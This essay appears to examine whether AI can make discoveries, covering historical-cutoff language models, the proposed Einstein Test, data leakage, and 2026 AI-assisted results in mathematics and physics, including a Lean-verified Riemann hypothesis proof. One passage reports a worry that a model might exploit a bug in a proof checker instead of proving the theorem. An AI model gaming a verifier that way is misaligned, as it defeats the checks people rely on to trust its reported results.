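There are easier ways to hide the answer, but they are less reliable. One is to tell a modern model to behave as if it were 1905. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) warn in *Time Machine Experiments* that this doesn't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when the question is linked to later events only by cause and effect. Another is to disguise the question, as Mishra, Sahu and colleagues do in *AInstein* by removing the technical vocabulary from landmark discoveries and turning them into conceptual puzzles. But a model may recognise a famous idea in plain words, and whoever writes the puzzle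 has already decided which facts matter.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, asked whether a model with a training cutoff of 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. But Einstein had thought of the equivalence principle in 1907, and in 1911 he used it to predict that the Sun bends starlight. A model that had read everything up to 1911 would therefore start with the idea that Zahavy thinks a language model couldn't come up with. The remaining work was mostly what Zahavy counts as deduction, so he could accept that the model had succeeded without changing his view. A cutoff of 1906 would test his claim much better.

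David Benrimoh, David Harel, Nace Mikus, Peter Stone and Ariel Rosenfeld have proposed a full procedure, which they call the Einstein Test:

1. The developers submit the system's design and training procedure to the testers.
2. A committee of experts chooses a past breakthrough without telling the developers beforehand. It gives the system all the knowledge available up to that point, and the testers check that the system has learned from nothing else.
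3. The testers describe the problems that scientists of the time could not solve.
4. The system may ask for experiments. A team of experts supplies the results if scientists of the time had them or could have obtained them. If the experiment was not feasible then, the system can design another one, and the team has to get it done.

The run ends when the system reports success, keeps giving a wrong answer or stops trying. The system passes if its solution is formally equivalent to the historical one, or better than it. The five researchers leave open how much time the system gets and how many breakthroughs it must reproduce.

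Letting the system ask for experiments is a strength because, as Pearl points out, observations alone can't settle many questions about causes. The third step is riskier. The five warn against a "guiding hand" that points to facts whose importance became clear only later, but they do this in one of their own examples. For special relativity, they suggest asking the system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks, which nobody had observed in 1905. Time dilation is a conclusion of the theory, so a system that received it as a fact would already have a large part of the answer.

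They also say the result is clear, because the system either reproduces the breakthrough or doesn't. But special relativity had a rival that made the same predictions. The Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz had explained the behaviour of light by supposing that it travels through an invisible medium, the ether, and that bodies shrink as they move through it. In 1905 the French mathematician Henri Poincaré corrected Lorentz's equations, which then matched Einstein's. A machine that produced this theory would have a formally equivalent solution but a different explanation, so the judges would still have to decide whether they were testing for the equations or for Einstein's account of space and time.

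### The models so far

Three historical-cutoff models show how far researchers have got. Michael Hla trained GPT-1900, the model behind his project Machina Mirabilis, on text from before 1900. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which learned from 54 billion tokens (words or parts of words) written between 1700 and 1913. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained the largest of the three, Talkie, on 260 billion tokens from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026).

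Luo and colleagues gave all three some standard tests, along with Qwen3-4B, a small modern model. One test has hard multiple-choice questions in school science, and in another the model must give the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. They also described historical events from before each old model's cutoff, and asked what had happened and when.

| | Parameters | Cutoff | School science | Everyday scenes | Past events recalled |
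|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 1900 | 23.9% | 32.3% | 5.6% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 27.9% | 36.1% | 6.2% |
| Talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 35.6% | 49.8% | 34.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 2025 | 51.6% | 65.9% | not tested |

Guessing would score about 25 per cent on the first two tests. Some of the gap comes from the wording. When Luo and colleagues rewrote the everyday scenes in the prose of the 1800s, GPT-1900 rose to 36 per cent and TypewriterLM to 40, while Qwen3-4B fell to 54. Talkie scored 52 per cent, almost level with Qwen3-4B, but the other two were still far behind.

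GPT-1900 is the only one of the three models with a cutoff before both of Einstein's theories. It is also the weakest, and does no better than chance on school science. If a model this weak produced a sentence that sounded like the equivalence principle, the sentence would more likely have come from the wording of the prompt, modern text in its later training, or luck over many attempts than from an understanding of gravity.

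TypewriterLM could in principle attempt general relativity, but Talkie can't, because popular books had covered both theories by 1930. Levine and colleagues suggest testing Talkie on inventions and discoveries from shortly after its cutoff, such as Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent and Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. They repeat Hassabis's question about general relativity but don't report trying to answer it.

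Researchers tested whether models trained on pre-1931 text could learn to program. Each prompt contained a few short programs in Python, a modern programming language, and then a new problem. A model had 100 attempts at each problem, and the researchers counted the problems it solved at least once. The models did far worse than models of the same design trained on modern text, but slowly improved with size. Every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, the prompt included a program that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model wrote the decoder by copying that program and changing a plus sign to a minus.

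Levine and colleagues think this success suggests that the model understands inverse functions. They may be right, but with 100 attempts, a model that copied the example and made small changes might also find the minus sign by luck. It would be more convincing if the model reversed several unfamiliar operations on the first attempt.

Sloan (2026), in *Talkie and Claude (no, the other one)*, compares the model Talkie with a clever person from the 1930s, who could easily learn Python, and concludes that Talkie can't really do so. The comparison is useful because it involves an ordinary human ability, whereas hardly anyone could discover relativity. But it isn't quite fair, because the person would have weeks of lessons and could run programs to see what went wrong, while Talkie had only a few examples in a prompt.

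Levine and colleagues planned to train a model at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, by the summer of 2026. Later that year, Yakura and colleagues still described Talkie as one of the largest models of this kind.

### Leaks from the future

Later knowledge is hard to keep out of old text because libraries add catalogue notes, and modern editors add introductions and footnotes. An earlier version of Talkie, with 7 billion parameters, could describe Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and his New Deal laws, which came after its cutoff. The current version can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

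Luo and colleagues measured such leaks by testing each model on events after its cutoff. TypewriterLM gave a fully correct answer, including the year, for only about one of 1,168 later events, and for about seven when the year was ignored. But it could date and describe only 6.2 per cent of the events from before its cutoff, so its failure on later ones is weak evidence that its training data didn't mention them.

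They traced two of the leaks, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to multivolume publications. The library's records can give such a series the date of its first volume, so later volumes passed the filter. This error is especially dangerous for a test on physics. The *Philosophical Magazine*, for example, began in 1798 and published articles on relativity more than a century later.

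In a thread under eqmvii's comment on the forum Hacker News, the writer Gwern raised a subtler problem. People may have preserved, printed and scanned some old documents because they turned out to be on the right track towards relativity. A collection could then point towards the answer even if all its dates were correct. Adding the forgotten papers that pointed the wrong way would help, if they survive.

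### Hints from the examiners

The examiners can also give the answer away accidentally. Suppose a physics textbook from 1906 contains a thousand facts, and the examiners include just two in the prompt: that all bodies fall at the same rate and that someone inside an accelerating box feels heavier. There are 499,500 ways to choose two facts from a thousand, so giving the model the right pair saves it about 19 bits of searching. More importantly, it reveals that these facts belong together, which was much of Einstein's insight.

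Later training is another source of hints. A model that has only learned to predict text tends to continue a question instead of answering it, so developers train it further to hold a conversation. Levine and colleagues trained Talkie on questions and answers from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, then rewarded the answers that Claude Sonnet 4.6, a modern model, preferred. They admit that this shapes Talkie's behaviour in ways that don't belong to its period. After this training, the 7-billion-parameter version wrote its answers as lists, like a modern website.

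A model's habit of making lists does no harm to a test on relativity, but training the model with a judge that has knowledge of modern physics would. Rewarding the answers the judge found most promising would steer the model towards modern physics. Even a judge that only says yes or no can pass on up to one bit per answer, so 10,000 answers could convey up to 10,000 bits, more than enough to state the equivalence principle.

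Luo and colleagues avoided much of this by building every training answer from words in an old source text, apart from a short list of words such as "the" and "this". But this method leaves the model without the long training on difficult problems that has made recent models good at reasoning. Giving a 1906 model that training would require problems and marks from before 1906, for instance from old examination papers.

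### Too few old books

Researchers can't make a historical-cutoff model as strong as a current one just by spending more money, because there isn't enough old text. Developers train current models on many trillions of tokens. For a 1930 cutoff, Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. A 1906 cutoff would leave less text.

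Much of the text is also badly transcribed. Software that turns scanned pages into text makes so many mistakes that, for the same amount of computing, a model trained on its output performs only 30 per cent as well as one trained on versions typed by people. Simple automatic corrections raise this to 70 per cent. Newer software is more accurate, but Levine and colleagues found that it sometimes inserts modern facts. Older programs handle only the simplest page layouts well, so pages of equations probably contain more errors than novels.

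Language is another limitation. Luo and colleagues trained TypewriterLM entirely on English, and Talkie's text is mostly English. Einstein and Max Planck published in German, and Poincaré wrote mainly in French. The training text of an English-only model with a cutoff of 1911 might not include the equivalence principle, which would make Hassabis's test harder than he intended. It would also lack much of the physics Einstein had read. Only 0.13 per cent of TypewriterLM's text comes from the collection of Royal Society papers, although the library books that make up nearly all the rest include some science.

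### What a pass would show

Suppose a large model with a carefully checked training cutoff of 1906 was given only the open problems of its time and produced the equivalence principle, with an account of why it mattered. Penrose would have to give up the claim that no program can do this, unless he denied that the discovery took any understanding. The result would also refute Zahavy's claim about language models if the model had learned from text alone.

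Deutsch could still object that the testers chose the problem. To address this, they could give the model a library and no question, and see whether it noticed the conflict between Newton's gravity and special relativity. He could also object that the developers had found the missing idea without realizing it. The first step of the Einstein Test helps here. The developers have to describe their method before anyone knows the result, so Deutsch could say in advance whether he considered it ordinary.

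Special relativity would be a less demanding test than general relativity. By the end of 1904 Lorentz had published most of the equations, and Poincaré had stated that the laws of physics should be the same for all observers in steady motion. A defender of the gap view could say that a machine given this material only had to recombine it. Defenders of the continuum view would answer that Einstein had the same material and that people make discoveries by recombining what they have. The machine's success would not settle the argument, because the two sides disagree as much about what Einstein did as about what the machine did.

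### What a failure would show

A failure by any of the three models described here is almost no evidence for or against a gap, because the models are so weak that both sides would expect them to fail.

Even a failure by a much stronger model would be hard to interpret, because nearly everyone who had the chance to discover general relativity failed to. Deutsch thinks all those people were universal explainers, so he can't treat failure as a sign that a machine isn't one. People can also be much better at learning than at discovery. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, says he got top marks at school and could predict his exam questions, but as a doctoral student he was shocked to find that he was a mediocre researcher who could rarely invent anything that wasn't already in a book.

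A pattern of failures across many tests would be more informative. Researchers could train a series of increasingly large models with the same cutoff and test whether each can make discoveries ranging from minor patents to general relativity. They could add tasks that ordinary people manage, such as learning to program. If the continuum view is right, the models should make the minor discoveries first and then harder ones. If the models became good at programming and forecasting but never produced even a modest new explanation, that would support the gap view. Each model would need thousands of attempts at each problem, and someone would have to pick out the successful one without using modern knowledge. Otherwise, the examiner would again be contributing part of the discovery.

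Benrimoh and his colleagues suggest that a system that passes tests on past discoveries should then try to make new ones. On an unsolved problem, researchers can use the strongest current models, because no complete answer exists yet that could have leaked into the training data. But they also have no known answer to compare the result with. In mathematics, at least, a computer can check a formal proof of a new theorem even if nobody knew the proof beforehand.

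## What AI results in mathematics show

AI has advanced further in mathematics than in any other field. At the end of 2025, AI systems were solving open problems that turned out to be easy. Within a year, a mathematician working with a language model had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the field's most famous open problem.

### The problems Erdős left

Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists on a website. In November 2025, according to Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* (2025), OpenAI claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten of them, but the model had found existing solutions online that nobody had noticed. Ten days later, the company Harmonic announced that its system Aristotle had taken six hours to prove problem 124, which had been open for over 30 years. A proof checker accepted the proof, but Bloom pointed out that Aristotle had solved the easier of the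 problem's two versions, which was about as hard as a competition problem. Terence Tao explained that this version was easy because Erdős had left out a condition in two of the three papers where he discussed the problem, and without that condition the answer follows from a known result.

Google DeepMind's results in 2026 were harder to dismiss. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that DeepMind's system solved nine Erdős problems without human help, including two that had been open for 56 years. The system combined language models with Lean, a language for writing formal proofs, so each solution came with a proof that a computer could check.

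In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a general-purpose language model had disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture. OpenAI's staff had tried the model on a set of Erdős problems. *How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics* (Burtsev, He and colleagues, 2026) called the disproof perhaps the first major mathematical result produced by a machine. Outside mathematicians, including Bloom, Noga Alon and Timothy Gowers, checked the proof by reading it and published their own account of how it works.

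### How the unit distance proof works

The problem is to find the largest number of pairs that can be exactly one unit apart among *n* points on a plane. A square grid with unit spacing gives about 2*n* pairs, because each point has four nearest neighbours and each pair involves two points. Erdős found that a grid gives more pairs if we choose a longer distance that occurs in many directions, then shrink the grid until that distance is 1. On a grid of points with whole-number coordinates, the distance 5 occurs in 12 directions, four along the axes and eight like (3, 4). The distance √1105 occurs in 32 directions, which gives about 16*n* pairs.

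The number 32 comes from factorising. We can write 1105 as 5 × 13 × 17, and each of these primes splits again if we allow *i*, the square root of −1:

5 = (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*), 13 = (3 + 2*i*)(3 − 2*i*), 17 = (4 + *i*)(4 − *i*)

Multiplying one factor from each pair gives a point at distance √1105 from the centre. There are 8 ways to choose the factors, and rotating each resulting point by quarter turns gives 32 points in total. Each extra prime of this kind doubles the number of directions. But the primes get larger, so the grid has to get much larger, and the number of pairs of points grows only slightly faster than *n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. Under his conjecture, for any fixed exponent above 1, such as 1.001, a large enough set of points would always have fewer than *n*<sup>1.001</sup> pairs.

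The model's proof replaces the numbers *a* + *bi* with larger number systems, in which each number corresponds to a point in each of *d* planes instead of one. It collects the numbers whose points all lie within a certain distance of the centre, then keeps only their positions in the first plane. Erdős used more and more primes in one number system, whereas the new proof fixes the list of primes and increases *d*. Each prime then splits into *d* pairs of factors, so there are far more ways to choose one factor from each pair. Some choices are unusable, but the number of directions still grows like *B*<sup>*d*</sup>, for some *B* greater than 1, while the number of points, *n*, grows like *C*<sup>*d*</sup>. Each point therefore has about *n*<sup>δ</sup> neighbours at distance 1, where δ = log *B* / log *C*. Since δ doesn't shrink as *d* grows, there are about *n*<sup>1+δ</sup> pairs in total,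 and the conjecture is false. Will Sawin, a number theorist, soon showed that the exponent can be 1.014.

The argument needs suitable number systems with *d* as large as we like and numbers that don't become too sparse. Number theorists have known how to find them since the 1960s, when Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich proved that certain towers of number systems never end.

So the proof is an unexpected combination of Erdős's own method and a sixty-year-old theory that geometers had not thought to use on this problem. It introduces no new concept. The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* described a smaller example in 2025, in which the model solved a problem in algebraic geometry with techniques from another part of the subject. In Boden's terms, both are combinational creativity. Even so, anyone who follows the unit distance proof learns that Erdős's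 grids fall short because a single number system soon runs out of small primes.

### From fluids to the Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann linked the prime numbers to the points where a function now called the zeta function equals zero. He conjectured that all of these zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on one line in the complex plane, the critical line. If this conjecture, the Riemann hypothesis, is true, the number of primes up to any point always stays close to a simple estimate.

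In the summer of 2026, Jarred Sumner of Anthropic asked an internal version of the company's model Claude to settle the hypothesis, and guided its work. The model failed, but it proved that more than 67.25 per cent of the zeros lie on the line and are simple, meaning not repeated. The previous best was about 42 per cent on the line. Anthropic says the model had copies of itself look for errors and counterexamples, searched 54 papers to see whether the result was known, and recommended that a human number theorist check it. According to the acknowledgements of Claude (2026), two of Anthropic's mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, then rederived the result independently, and another employee organised a Lean version.

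The figure itself was an old one:

2 − (½ + (1/√2) cot(1/√2)) = 0.6725

In the 1970s, mathematicians proved that at least this proportion of zeros are simple, assuming the Riemann hypothesis. The new proof reaches the same figure without that assumption, so it looks more like an extension of a known method than a new theory.

In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The problem is whether the equations of fluid motion can break down when a flow starts out smooth. Computational Complexity (2026) reports that OpenAI formalised its whole result in the proof assistant Lean. Hours before the announcement, Tristan Buckmaster had described progress he had made with Alpöge, which built on a programme started by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Because people had already laid out one approach to the problem, it is hard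 to say how much credit for the idea belongs to any model.

OpenAI then released 706 results at once in October, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), the company warned that results without a Lean proof could contain errors. The results included the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which says that the zeros stay at least a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they can occur.

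Alpöge published his proof of the full hypothesis on 20 November. It consists of 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). He and Claude had worked on it since 6 October. Alpöge chose the direction, and he says that at the end Claude "far outpaced me". For example, IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that Claude suggested how long to make the argument's chain of theta lifts, which turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. Claude's suggested length was the square root of a quantity X in the argument. Alpöge admits he hasn't mastered some of the mathematics involved.

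In this collaboration, the human set the strategy and the model contributed technical ideas that he could not have come up with himself. The collaboration is therefore weaker evidence than DeepMind's nine solutions about what a model can do alone, but much stronger evidence that a model can contribute to hard mathematics.

### What a Lean check certifies

Lean has a small central program, the kernel, that checks whether each step of a proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps. For the Riemann proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four conditions, which a post on the Xena Project's blog had set out eight days before the proof appeared:

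1. The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had already vetted the version in Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean.
2. The files compile without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
3. The theorem they prove is exactly that statement. Two separate tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid, according to Lean's kernel and several independent checkers.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT also confirmed that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, so nobody had added the conclusion as an assumption. Two of the independent checkers took about 28 and 3 minutes.

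A checker can have bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Joachim Breitner (2026), who works on Lean, recalls that AI models found a number of them in 2026, and some people worried that a model might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. He says he has never seen a model do this unless somebody asked it to. He had just written a checker with a formal proof of its correctness, and it was one of those that accepted the Riemann proof.

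The first condition depends most on human judgement. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that the kernel shows only that the proof proves the statement written in Lean, and a person has to judge whether that is the statement in the title. This can go wrong even without Lean, as in Problem 124, where Erdős's own wording did not always state the hard problem. The claim also has to match what was checked. The Riemann proof covers the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, but unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) notes that it leaves wider versions open. The Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, because its rules require publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance.

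These checks remove much of the doubt that Mossel raised about AI discoveries. Readers can see that the theorem is true without a transcript, and no one had published a proof for the model to copy. But the checks don't show what the ideas were or who had them.

### Proving that and explaining why

A proof can establish that a theorem is true without showing why. The philosopher Marc Lange illustrates this in *Aspects of Mathematical Explanation* (2014) with a calculator keypad. Typing any row, column or diagonal of the digits 1 to 9 in either direction, and then in reverse, gives a number such as 123321 or 147741. All sixteen such numbers are divisible by 37. We can prove this by dividing each one, but it still looks like a coincidence.

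A second proof starts from the fact that the three digits are always evenly spaced. Call them *a*, *a* + *d* and *a* + 2*d*. The six-digit number is then

111,111*a* + 12,210*d*

and 37 divides both 111,111 and 12,210. Lange thinks this proof explains the result because what strikes us is that all sixteen numbers share a property, and the proof treats all sixteen in the same way.

Mark Steiner had earlier proposed a different test in *Mathematical Explanation* (1978). Under this test, an explanatory proof shows that the theorem depends on a characteristic property of the things it is about, so that we can change the property and see how the theorem changes. Here the property is even spacing. 37 divides 135531, since 1, 3 and 5 are evenly spaced even though they are not in a line on the keypad, but it doesn't divide 124421, since 1, 2 and 4 are not evenly spaced. We could not have learned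 either fact from the sixteen divisions. Steiner's test is close to what Deutsch means by reach and by being hard to vary, and the sixteen divisions resemble the Babylonian table.

Lean would accept both proofs. The unit distance proof does fairly well on Steiner's test, because it identifies the feature that limited Erdős's grids and shows what happens when that feature changes. The August result on zeros does worse. About three weeks after it came out, a speaker at the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics described its main mechanism as "not transparent" and presented a shorter and conceptually simpler proof. Although the model proved the result first, the later proof better explains why it is true.

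The Riemann proof is an extreme case. Kevin Buzzard, who helped to verify it, told Hindustan Times that mathematicians knew the proof was correct but "we just don't know what the proof is" (*AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*). Alpöge withheld Claude's version in ordinary language, which he said was unreadable and over 250,000 pages long. *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (IBTimes Australia, 2026) reports that he later apologised for a joke about that figure. Much of the length may be padding. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reports that one team cut the Lean code to about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original.

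People also produce proofs before they understand them. In 2019 the mathematician Peter Scholze finished an important proof so convoluted that he wasn't sure it was right, and he turned to Lean users for help (Quanta Magazine, 2021). In 1799 Paolo Ruffini took 500 pages to argue that no general formula solves equations of the fifth degree. His proof had a gap, and in 1824 Niels Henrik Abel proved the result in six pages. Tao calls this last stage giving a theorem "its right proof rather than its first proof", in a lecture quoted in McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026). An obscure first proof therefore doesn't show that the prover works differently from people. It does mean that the explanatory part of the work is unfinished, and so far people have done most of that part.

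### Are there new ideas in it?

Jonathan Keating of Oxford found that the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis combines many familiar ideas that people had toyed with but never put together. His first impression of the full proof was that it uses "completely different ingredients". The Lean and Mathlib communities also referred to "the new ideas in this proof" in their statement. James Maynard, also at Oxford, thought it was too early to say how much of the proof was a deep conceptual breakthrough and how much relied on existing techniques.

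The mathematician Kit Yates thinks people will remember the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as the moment when AI overtook them in mathematics (Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). Tony Zador, who says he is no mathematician, used a program to map which fields the proof draws on. He writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that, as far as anyone can yet tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, and he compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue's brute-force search in chess. The comparison seems premature, because a prover has to invent intermediate statements, whereas Deep Blue could list every legal move.

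Tao said in March 2026 that mathematicians prized the Riemann hypothesis partly because they were fairly sure it needed a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Many of them also believed that AI could not supply either. At least one of these beliefs must now be wrong, unless Alpöge supplied the new part himself. If the proof turns out to use only known tools in known ways, the problem was less deep than people thought. If it contains a new connection, it resembles the unit distance proof. Only a new type of mathematics would be unlike any earlier AI result.

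### Set problems and moving bars

A defender of the gap view can accept all these theorems. People posed the problems, and the machine always had a definite target. Lean could also check whether a proposed proof worked, which nothing can do for a proposed explanation of dark matter. The Riemann proof answers a yes-or-no question and adds no axioms, so it is the kind of work that Gödel left to machines in his 1956 letter. Riemann's own achievement was instead what mathematicians call theory building. He saw that the zeros of a function govern the primes before anyone had asked about those zeros. In an example from the Hindustan Times article, a calculator can't subtract three from two until somebody has thought of negative numbers.

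Defenders of the continuum view answer that most human mathematics is also work on set problems. Andrew Wiles spent seven years on Fermat's Last Theorem, which Pierre de Fermat had stated more than 350 years earlier, and nobody says he was only calculating. An answer that can be checked may still be hard to find, as the library of all possible books shows. A long proof also contains thousands of smaller statements that nobody set, and whoever chooses them is conjecturing and dropping the ones that fail. Even the August result was not the one Sumner had asked for. Deutsch could reply that all these choices served a goal people had set, and that the August theorem partly answered the original question rather than posing a better one.

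Continuum theorists also complain, with some justification, that their opponents keep raising the standard. In 2025 Bloom said that problem 124 was not an example of an AI solving a truly difficult or important open problem on its own, but such an example appeared six months later. In June 2026 Burtsev and colleagues wrote that the deepest advances need radically new concepts, which no AI system had been able to invent. After November, the main question about the Riemann proof became whether it contained such concepts. But Bloom was accurately describing one result and set no limit on what machines could do. Deutsch's standard has not changed either. He was asking for new explanations, and for a program that chooses its own problems, well before any language model could prove a theorem.

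"A radically new concept" is a loose standard, and mathematicians will find it easier to apply by looking at how a concept is used later. Complex numbers began as a trick for solving cubic equations and became indispensable elsewhere. If a definition that first appeared in Claude's part of the proof proves useful to people working on other problems, it will be hard to deny that a machine helped build a theory.

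### Forecasts that failed

In 1958 Simon and Newell, on the continuum side, made the boldest early prediction, that within ten years a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, a question in algebra from the 1930s. Even if that result counts as important, the prediction was off by almost thirty years, and few mathematicians would rank the proof with the results of 2026.

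Defenders of the gap view have mostly avoided giving dates. Deutsch's claims are about explanations, not theorems, so none of these results contradicts them. Lovelace's denial that the Analytical Engine could anticipate new truths is harder to defend, since the engine could run Claude with enough time and memory. She could still say that people supplied the analysis through the training text, though that text contained no proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

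By 2025, forecasts of AI's progress in mathematics were usually too cautious. Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 ‘100년 난제’ 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025) quotes Kyu-Hwan Lee of the University of Connecticut, who compared AI to a bright graduate student and thought it might reach the level of a postdoctoral researcher within a few years. Forecasters were still too cautious after seeing the results of 2026. Understanding AI reports that experienced forecasters gave a 10 per cent chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. In October, Tao said that the Riemann hypothesis was still beyond AI and suggested that people and machines together might make progress on it around 2050, but Alpöge announced the proof five weeks later.

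## Who proposes the theory and who chooses the problem in AI-assisted science

Lean can check a finished mathematical proof, but it can't check whether a physical theory is true, because a theory can be free of mathematical errors and still be wrong about the world. AI systems nonetheless took part in several notable results in theoretical physics in 2026. Their contributions are easier to see if we separate four jobs: choosing the problem, having the central idea, doing the derivation and checking it.

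### Four results in physics

Gluons carry the strong force, which binds quarks inside protons and neutrons. Physicists describe a collision of gluons by an amplitude, a number whose squared size gives the probability of an outcome. For decades, most of them assumed that, in the simplest approximation, the amplitude is zero when one gluon spins the opposite way to all the others. Andrew Strominger of Harvard, Alex Lupsasca of OpenAI and two other physicists found that it can be nonzero under certain conditions. According to NDTV's *ChatGPT Spends 12 Hours Reasoning To Derive New Physics Formula*, they worked out the cases up to six gluons by hand, but their expressions were too complicated to simplify.

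Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro then proposed an answer, and that a more powerful in-house model proved it correct after running for 12 hours. The physicists spent a week analysing the solution, checking it by hand and writing it up. They confirmed that the formula obeys a known rule for building large amplitudes from smaller ones and behaves properly when the energy of one gluon approaches zero.

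BACON also guessed a general formula from a few worked cases when it was applied to the planets, but its users told it which forms of law to consider, and it could not prove anything. Strominger said there was a moment when he felt he was "working with a creative person", though he added that this was all psychological. He had carefully picked a problem that a group of experts had failed to solve but understood well enough to state clearly to a machine.

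Another result began when Matt von Hippel, who used to work on amplitudes, challenged AI companies to solve one of that field's big outstanding problems. Staff at Anthropic asked Claude which problem it was most likely to solve, then told it to compute a six-particle amplitude at nine loops in a simplified relative of the theory of gluons. Loops are successive corrections to an amplitude, and each is much harder to calculate than the last. The staff mostly just told Claude to keep going until it finished. The computing cost one to two thousand dollars, and in September the physicist Lance Dixon validated the answer with his own techniques. Claude seems to have used known methods throughout.

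In October Nathaniel Craig, a particle theorist spending a year at OpenAI, published a preprint on a roughly fifty-year-old problem. Physicists can make the theory of the strong force precise by replacing continuous spacetime with a lattice, a grid of points. This is much harder for the weak force, which acts differently on left-handed and right-handed particles. In 1998 Martin Lüscher solved the problem for a simpler class of forces. Craig proposed a strategy for extending Lüscher's result and revised it over several rounds with GPT-6 Astra and outside experts. Astra led the final proof. Craig, who seems never to have written about lattices before, calls the model "essential to this result". The result goes beyond Lüscher's but is still far from a full definition of the theory in continuous spacetime.

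The most ambitious claim came in November, when Chandrasekaran proposed a quantum theory of gravity that he had developed with Astra's help (*An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone*, 2026).

| | Who chose the problem | Who had the central idea | Who did the derivation | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gluon amplitudes | Strominger | GPT-5.2 Pro, which proposed the general formula | An in-house OpenAI model | The physicists, by hand |
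| Nine loops | Claude, among problems of a kind von Hippel had named | Nobody; the methods were known | Claude | Dixon |
| Lattice fermions | Craig | Craig, building on Lüscher | Mostly Astra | Craig and colleagues proposed tests, and Astra ran them, some in Lean |
| Quantum gravity | Chandrasekaran | Not stated | Chandrasekaran and Astra | Nobody has confirmed it |

A machine had a part in choosing the problem only in the nine-loop case. It had only to identify which of the field's known problems it could probably solve, whereas a physicist choosing a problem also considers whether the answer would matter.

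### A claim to have quantised gravity

Physicists usually try to quantise gravity by starting from a fixed spacetime and treating small ripples in it as particles, called gravitons. When they calculate how gravitons scatter, they get infinities that they can't remove as they do for the other forces. Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, who is at Stanford and also works for OpenAI, starts instead from the light rays around a finite region. In outline, his construction has four steps:

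1. Take two events, one after the other, and the region between them that a signal from the earlier event can reach and still get to the later one. Physicists call it a causal diamond. Two cones of light rays form its boundary, and they meet at a surface called the corner.
2. Einstein's equations restrict which data are possible on the boundary. On a cone of light rays, these restrictions are simple enough to solve exactly. What remains is two functions along each ray and some data at the corner.
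3. Turn those remaining quantities into quantum operators.
4. Join neighbouring diamonds by summing over every possible state of the boundary they share.

Chandrasekaran claims that each sum in the last step is finite. As a check, he calculates the amplitude for a pair of gravitons to appear and annihilate, and gets a finite answer, although the usual method of expanding in powers of the strength of gravity gives an infinite one. A much simpler sum shows how this can happen:

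∫₁<sup>∞</sup> d*k* / (*k*(1 + *gk*)) = log(1 + 1/*g*)

If *g* is 0.01, this is about 4.6. But expanding in powers of *g* starts with setting *g* to zero, which leaves the integral of 1/*k*. That integral is infinite, so the expansion introduces an infinity even though the quantity itself is finite.

He also claims that a diamond of limited size has only a finite number of independent states. He measures size with a kind of clock, which records how far along a light ray the diamond's corner lies. In a two-dimensional model of gravity, which has no gravitational waves, infinitely many independent states fit in a diamond of limited size. In four dimensions, gravitational waves focus the light rays, which changes the clock's reading, so a limit on the reading also limits the waves. If this argument holds up, it is an explanation in Deutsch's sense, because it gives a reason for the finite number,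 and that reason depends on the waves.

From this he derives the entropy of a black hole. Each state *i* has a horizon area, and *s*<sub>*i*</sub> is a quarter of that area in natural units. The theory gives the state a weight of e<sup>−*s*<sub>*i*</sub></sup>, so its probability is *p*<sub>*i*</sub> = e<sup>−*s*<sub>*i*</sub></sup>/*Z*, where *Z* is the sum of all the weights. The entropy is then

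−Σ *p*<sub>*i*</sub> log *p*<sub>*i*</sub> = (average of *s*) + log *Z*

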